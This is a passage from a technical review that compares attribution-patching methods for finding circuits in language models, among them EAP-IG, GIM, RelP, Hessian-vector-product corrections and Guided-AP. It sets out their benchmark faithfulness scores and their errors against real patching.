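| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 2.07 | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Colours | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
| Colours | Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
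| ARC Challenge | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Average of all 11 | | 0.93 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

EAP-IG-inputs beat plain EAP in all 11 cases. EAP-IG-activations takes far more compute but did worse than EAP-IG-inputs on average, and worse than plain EAP in four cases. GIM beat all three methods every time with about as much compute as plain EAP, and its lead was largest on the multiple-choice tasks.

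GIM didn't beat every method on the benchmark, though. Mueller and colleagues also applied IG to nodes, which they defined as single dimensions of each component's output, and scored 1.87 on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 8B. Edin and colleagues leave the node methods out of their table.

On CMD, the differences mostly disappear. The averages over the 11 cases are 0.075 for EAP, 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations. IG helped most clearly on name completion in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where it cut the distance from 0.15 to 0.02 or less. In GPT-2 small, all three methods scored 0.03 on the same task. On ARC Challenge, plain EAP did best at 0.18, compared with 0.22 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.37 for EAP-IG-activations.

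GIM also performed about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR comes from telling helpful edges apart from harmful ones, since CMD circuits are chosen without regard to the sign of the scores. They also argue that CMD can make a method look worse for correctly giving a harmful edge a large negative score, because the circuit will then include that edge, which can lower faithfulness.

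Their objection has some merit for small circuits, but Gemma's average CPR of 3.54 on name completion means that GIM's circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding the components that support an answer, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour.

The CPR results also depend on the test set. On the private set, EAP-IG-inputs still scored 1.89 on name completion in GPT-2 small, but its score on ARC Challenge fell from 0.98 to 0.31, close to random. Edin and colleagues report GIM's results only for the public set.

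Neither team ran AtP\* on MIB. The benchmark's nodes are mostly whole heads and MLP blocks, so a fair test would need the edge version of the QK fix. GradDrop would be at a disadvantage on CPR because it takes absolute values and so can't separate helpful edges from harmful ones. The QK fix without GradDrop keeps the sign, so it is the better candidate.

### When exact patching loses

MIB also includes real patching of every edge, which measures the effects that EAP approximates. Measuring single-edge effects accurately does not guarantee the best score. Real patching had the best CPR on name completion in GPT-2 small, with 2.30 against GIM's 2.24, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored only 1.21, below both forms of EAP-IG. Its CMD there was also worse than plain EAP's, at 0.49 compared with 0.15.

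Mueller and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that they used fewer examples for exact patching. A more basic possible reason is that exact patching measures the effect of each edge alone, and those effects may not predict what happens when a test removes thousands of edges together.

They also trained a small transformer to contain a known circuit, so that they could check which edges each method found. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, plain EAP 0.73, EAP-IG-inputs 0.71 and exact patching 0.28. So EAP-IG-inputs, the best of these on CPR in real language models, was no better at recovering this circuit than plain EAP, which uses a single gradient. This is only one artificial model with six layers, but the result shows that better single-edge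 estimates don't necessarily give a better circuit.

### RelP against real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used a standard much closer to $I(n)$. They took 100 prompt pairs for name completion, with the subject and the recipient swapped in the second prompt, and patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the real effects and each method's estimates. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. These are the results for five of their eight models, with plain attribution patching (AtP) first in each pair:

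| Model | Residual stream: AtP, RelP | Attention outputs: AtP, RelP | MLP outputs: AtP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP was more accurate than plain attribution patching in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 small, often by a wide margin. Plain attribution patching was already accurate for attention outputs in most models, so RelP had less to correct there. Qwen2-7B, the largest model, was difficult for both methods.

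None of this improvement comes from an attention rule. RelP has a rule that holds the attention weights constant, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left it out of these experiments and changed only how the gradient is computed for normalisation, activation functions and gated products. Because the gradient still passed through the softmax as usual, queries and keys wouldn't have scored zero, but saturation would still have shrunk their estimates.

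The correlations don't include either form of IG, so they can't show whether RelP estimates patching effects more accurately than IG does.

### RelP against IG in feature and neuron circuits

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did compare RelP with ten-step IG in a separate test on Pythia-70M. The task was subject-verb agreement, and the nodes were neurons or features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that describe each activation with a few features. They chose each circuit's nodes on 300 examples and measured its faithfulness on 100 others, replacing the nodes outside the circuit with their average activations. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as IG's overall, but more faithful when the nodes were neurons, or when they were features and the circuit left out the autoencoders' errors on attention and MLP outputs.

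Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times larger. They used four kinds of subject-verb agreement, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs for each. Their version of RelP did hold the attention weights constant. For IG, they interpolated activations and computed ten backward passes, whereas RelP needed one.

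RelP did better in almost every setting. With about 200 MLP neurons, it reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Completeness here means that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, which is unrelated to IG's completeness property. RelP also improved the circuits built from MLP outputs and the residual stream. It helped only slightly with autoencoder features for MLP outputs, and not at all with those for the residual stream.

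The choice of node mattered more than the choice between RelP and IG. With IG, circuits built from neurons inside the MLP block were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from single dimensions of the block's output.

A method can ignore every effect on attention weights and still beat IG in this test. The test removes only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running, so giving queries and keys a score of zero does not hurt a method's result. A neuron that matters mainly because it helps build a key could still get too low a score. The results suggest that 200 neurons can support subject-verb agreement without many such neurons, but this may not hold for tasks that depend on choosing which token to attend to.

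Arora and colleagues also report that RelP is the best-performing attribution method on MIB. GIM ranks first in Edin and colleagues' table, but the table doesn't include RelP, so it doesn't show which of the two is better.

### Why different measures favour different methods

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Suppose that out of 1,000 nodes, one has an effect of 10, a saturated key has an effect of 2, and the rest have none. A method that scores the key at zero and every other node correctly has a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. But the key is tied for last place with the 998 nodes that have no effect, so a researcher who patches nodes in rank order could need as many as 1,000 patches to find it.

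Correlation depends mostly on the largest effects, whereas the compute needed for verified recall depends on the worst-ranked node among those the researcher wants. A high correlation in the RelP results therefore doesn't rule out a badly ranked node. Plain attribution patching reached 0.98 on attention outputs in GPT-2 small, but in Zhang and Wang's GPT-2 example on name completion, the head with the seventh-largest effect ranked only 27th. Correlation also ignores scale. A method that divided every true effect by ten would still have a perfect correlation and ranking, but its estimates of how far each patch moves the output would be ten times too small.

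Faithfulness can reverse the order of the methods because it tests components together. In the earlier example with two redundant keys, patching either key alone changes the output by −0.010, and patching both changes it by −0.958. Exact patching and the QK fix rank both keys low, which is correct if $I(n)$ is the standard. But a small circuit built from that ranking leaves out both keys and loses almost the whole effect. A method that splits the joint effect between the keys keeps both in the circuit, although a recall test would count each as a false positive. Such redundancy could explain why GIM beat exact patching in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, but no one has shown that it does.

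A circuit can also omit a key that matters on its own and still be fully faithful, if the task works without that key once other harmful components are removed. High faithfulness therefore doesn't rule out false negatives in a ranking. The recall tests on Pythia are more relevant to claims about missed queries and keys than any MIB score, even though those tests leave out IG.

The replacement values can matter more than any of this. Mueller and colleagues scored edges using plain EAP with average activations instead of corrupted ones, while the benchmark still used corrupted values to test the circuits. On name completion in GPT-2 small, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.29 and CPR fell from 1.20 to 0.29, barely better than random. The mismatch is milder in Arora and colleagues' test, where they score neurons by the difference between paired prompts but replace the unselected ones with averages. Because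 IG follows a path to the corrupted activation, even a perfect integral would estimate the effect of a different intervention from the one used to measure faithfulness.

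## Errors that arise beyond the attention weights

The QK fix computes exactly how a patched query or key changes its own head, then relies on the gradient for everything after that head. Zhang and Wang argue that most of attribution patching's error arises in those later steps. They consider methods that correct only one function near the patched node, including AtP\* and GIM, incomplete by design. They propose measuring the curvature of the whole network after the node instead.

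### Adding the curvature term

With $\delta$ as the change that the patch makes and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the error of the first-order estimate is

$$I(n) - \hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L_3 \|\delta\|^3$$

where $L_3$ limits how fast the curvature changes along the patch. The reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate itself:

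$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n)|}$$

Curvature changes the estimate by about 10% at a score of 0.1, and can double or cancel it at a score near 1. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested. The flagged nodes included 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged nodes had errors that large.

$H$ is too big to write out, but we only need its product with $\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient. We take the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$, a single number, and a second backward pass through that number gives the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$. The dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ is the curvature term, and we add half of it to the plain estimate to get the corrected one.

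If the patch is large, the remainder $\Phi$ can be larger than the term we have just added. The multi-step version therefore splits the patch into $K$ equal steps, with $a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\delta$, and applies the correction to each:

$$\hat{I}_K(n) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\tfrac{1}{K}\,\nabla f(a_k)^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\Big]$$

The limit on the error shrinks with the square of $K$.

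In the running example, the second derivative of the attention weight is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, or −0.0066 at log-odds of 5. For a shift of −10, the curvature term is ½ × −0.0066 × 100, or about −0.33. Adding it to the plain −0.066 gives −0.39. Here is the same calculation for three keys:

| Starting log-odds, shift | Plain estimate | Reliability score | One step | Five steps | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
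| 5, −10 | −0.066 | 4.9 | −0.39 | −0.994 | −0.987 |
| 20, −40 | 0.000 | 20 | 0.000 | −0.283 | −1.000 |
| 0, −10 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.551 | −0.500 |

The score flags saturated keys, but the correction can't fix the estimate for the most saturated one because the softmax's curvature there is as close to zero as its slope. In the last row, the softmax has no curvature at an even split, so a fivefold overestimate gets a perfect reliability score. The QK fix gives the true effect in all three rows, so HVP is a poor substitute for recomputing the softmax when we can recompute it.

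Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score for every node and correcting only the flagged ones. This saves compute only when the correction takes several steps, because the score's numerator already contains the curvature term needed for the one-step correction.

### How far this counts against the QK fix

The central evidence comes from Zhang and Wang, who measured the second derivative of the metric with respect to a neuron's input and the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, for neurons in three model families. The first was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's second derivative gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

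These were MLP neurons, not queries or keys. The comparison also leaves out a factor. If $\phi$ is the activation function, $z$ its input and $f$ the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 f}{dz^2} = f'\,\phi''(z) + f''\,\phi'(z)^2$$

In the error, the neuron's own curvature, $\phi''$, is multiplied by the downstream slope $f'$, which varies in size and sign across neurons. Comparing the error with $\phi''$ alone could therefore show almost no correlation, even if $f''$ were zero and the entire error came from the neuron's own function.

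Other results in the same paper are a better test, and they support the opposite conclusion. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output, since the input determines the output, so only the estimates differ. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for estimates made at the input and 6.2% for those made at the output. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 35.2% and 4.3%. Most of the error at the input therefore came from the neuron's own function, not from the later network.

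Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after the activation function, and the QK fix recomputes the softmax instead of estimating its curvature. The failure of a local curvature estimate is therefore not evidence against either choice.

Zhang and Wang leave AtP\* out of their main comparison because it works on different nodes. Their smaller test, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, includes a method they call AtP\*, which has an error of 2.9% on attention heads, compared with 4.4% for plain attribution patching, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for HVP. They wrote the code for this version themselves and describe it as linearising the softmax's backward pass and suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes. The original AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and drops gradients one layer at a time. Zhang and Wang also scored head outputs, where the QK fix changes nothing, so the 2.9%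 doesn't measure the QK fix. There is still no test of HVP against the QK fix on queries and keys.

Later layers do cause errors in the estimates for head outputs. A head adds its output to the residual stream linearly, so any error must arise after that point. The median error for head outputs was 4% to 7% in four models, and HVP reduced it by 72% to 90%. The QK fix does not correct this kind of error. Recomputing the softmax and then applying HVP to the change in the attention weights could correct both this error and the softmax error, but neither paper tries this.

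### Which later functions cause the error

Normalisation was an obvious possible source of error in attribution patching. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to work without LayerNorm, its normalisation step. They then compared attribution patching with real patching of the residual stream on 480 name-completion prompts. The estimates were no more accurate than in a fine-tuned control that kept LayerNorm, so they conclude that other nonlinear functions probably cause the errors.

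This helps to interpret RelP's greater accuracy on the residual stream of the same model, where it changed the gradient only for normalisation and GELU. If normalisation contributes little, the error more likely comes from GELU, although the two experiments used different prompts and measures.

Changes in later attention weights seem to matter less overall. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the residual stream at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, then repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen. The summed effect stayed at 90% of its original size. But a sum can hide exceptions, such as a neuron that matters only because it helps build a saturated key, which would lose its whole effect when those weights are frozen.

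### Accuracy and cost against integrated gradients

For their main comparison, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of true effects. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and task | Plain | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps | IG, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
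| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |

Five-step HVP and ten-step IG use the same number of backward passes and have similar accuracy. They were statistically tied on seven of nine tests, and HVP was more accurate on the other two. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that one step of HVP doubled the error.

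GIM did worse than the plain method on 12 of 13 tests. It halves many gradients, which makes its scores the wrong size, but its rankings were also worse. On facts in Llama-3.1 8B, GIM found 24% of the true top five heads, compared with 46% for the plain method.

This version of IG moves one head at a time, so with enough steps it must converge to the true patching effect. Yet its error was still 40.6% on facts in Gemma-2 2B, and in Pythia-410M its error rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35. The estimates and the real patches may have measured slightly different interventions.

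The claim that IG is infeasible for large models also applies only to this version. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1 8B, ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes and gives the exact answer. IG on the input embeddings scores all the heads at once with compute equivalent to about 17 forward passes, but it estimates a joint effect rather than $I(n)$.

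HVP faces the same choice between isolated and joint effects. Zhang and Wang count its cost per head in the accuracy comparison, but elsewhere describe it as two backward passes for all heads together. If every head's change enters the product at once, the result for head $i$ is

$$\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

which adds the head's interactions with every other head to its own curvature. These interactions are not small. In a later paper, Zhang and colleagues (the same two researchers with Minxing Zheng) measured them across the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B. The root of their summed squares was typically 77 times the head's own curvature term.

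Isolating one head's curvature takes a separate Hessian-vector product (HVP), which took about as long as 15 real patches in the reported timings. On name completion in Gemma-2-9B, five-step HVP on 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds. For checking individual nodes, real patching is faster and exact.

Isolated HVP scores produced good circuits on MIB. The five-step version beat EAP-IG-inputs on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. But GIM's published CPR is as good or better wherever we can compare the two methods (for example, 3.54 against 2.15 on names in Gemma-2 2B), and GIM needs no separate calculation for each edge.

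### Guided-AP: learning from a few real patches

If a real patch costs less than an HVP, it makes sense to spend the compute on real patches and learn from the errors they reveal. This is the idea behind Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026. For a set $S$ of nodes that we patch, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(n) = \begin{cases} I(n) & \text{if } n \in S \\ \hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) + c_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

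The correction $c_n$ comes from the errors on patched nodes. There are two ways to learn it.

For a single prompt, every unpatched node in a layer gets the same correction. The method sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight neurons at random from each group. The correction is the median error of these 64 neurons. The method also patches another 192 neurons, chosen for having the largest estimates.

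This works when most errors in a layer have the same sign. Compared with spending the same time on verification alone, it lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The sample must be random, because when Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the 256 top-ranked neurons, the average error rose in eight of nine tests and nearly doubled on name completion in Gemma.

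A shared correction does little to fix false negatives because it shifts all the unpatched estimates by the same amount. The random sample could include a badly ranked neuron, but any given neuron has only a 64 in 14,336 (1 in 224) chance of being sampled.

With many prompts from one task, each component can have its own correction. Zhang and colleagues used 50 calibration prompts and made 1,600 patches in total, an average of 32 per prompt, always choosing the attention heads with the largest estimates. They learned two things about each head:

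- Its average signed error, which corrects the head's average effect over new prompts.
- The typical size of its error, which helps decide which heads to patch on each new prompt.

If a head's error is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the rest, its average error is zero and no correction helps. The head is still well worth patching, because every estimate is wrong by 0.5.

The signed correction removed about three-quarters of the error on factual completion and needed no patches on the new prompts. Averaging the 1,600 measured effects without the gradient estimates gave 6 to 15 times more error than correcting the estimates did.

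Learning which heads to patch was less successful. It was meant to beat simple verification, which patches the heads with the largest estimates, but calibration takes compute. In comparisons projected to 1,000 prompts, simple verification was significantly better in 108 of 120 cases, and learning was significantly better in none. With 16 patches per prompt, learning needed between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to match simple verification in the cases where it caught up. Even at 10,000 prompts, learning lowered the error on name completion by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B.

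### When calibration fails to transfer

A correction $c$ improves a head's average estimate only if it has the same sign as the average error on the new prompts and is less than twice as large. If the average error is −0.10, a correction of −0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but −0.25 leaves 0.15.

Guided-AP can break this condition because it runs calibration patches on a head only for prompts where the head's estimate is large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why the correction made estimates of the average effects less accurate on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B.

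The keys in the table of log-odds show how this could happen. Suppose a key starts from an even split on half the prompts, with an estimate of −2.5 and a true effect of −0.5. On the other half it is saturated, with an estimate of −0.066 and a true effect of −0.987. The estimates need corrections of +2.0 and −0.92, which average +0.54. But calibration would mostly patch the key on prompts where its estimate is −2.5, so its correction would be about +2.0. This would move the average estimate from −1.28 to +0.72, when the true average is −0.74.

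Guided-AP never patches a component whose estimate is small on every prompt. Calibration covered only 10% to 28% of the heads, depending on the model and task, and the rest kept their plain estimates. Guided-AP therefore keeps most of attribution patching's false negatives. Starting from estimates with the QK fix might bring saturated keys into the calibration set, but Zhang and colleagues used plain estimates in all their tests across prompts.

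Another form of calibration covers every head. It computes HVPs with random signs on the heads' changes, so that the interactions between heads cancel on average and leave each head's own curvature. On name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the error of the average effects by about 8%, whereas Guided-AP had raised it. On factual completion, it reduced the error by 46%, less than Guided-AP did, because curvature at the clean activation accounts for only part of the error of a large patch. Patching each head on randomly chosen prompts would also remove the selection bias, but it uses many more patches on heads that turn out not to matter.
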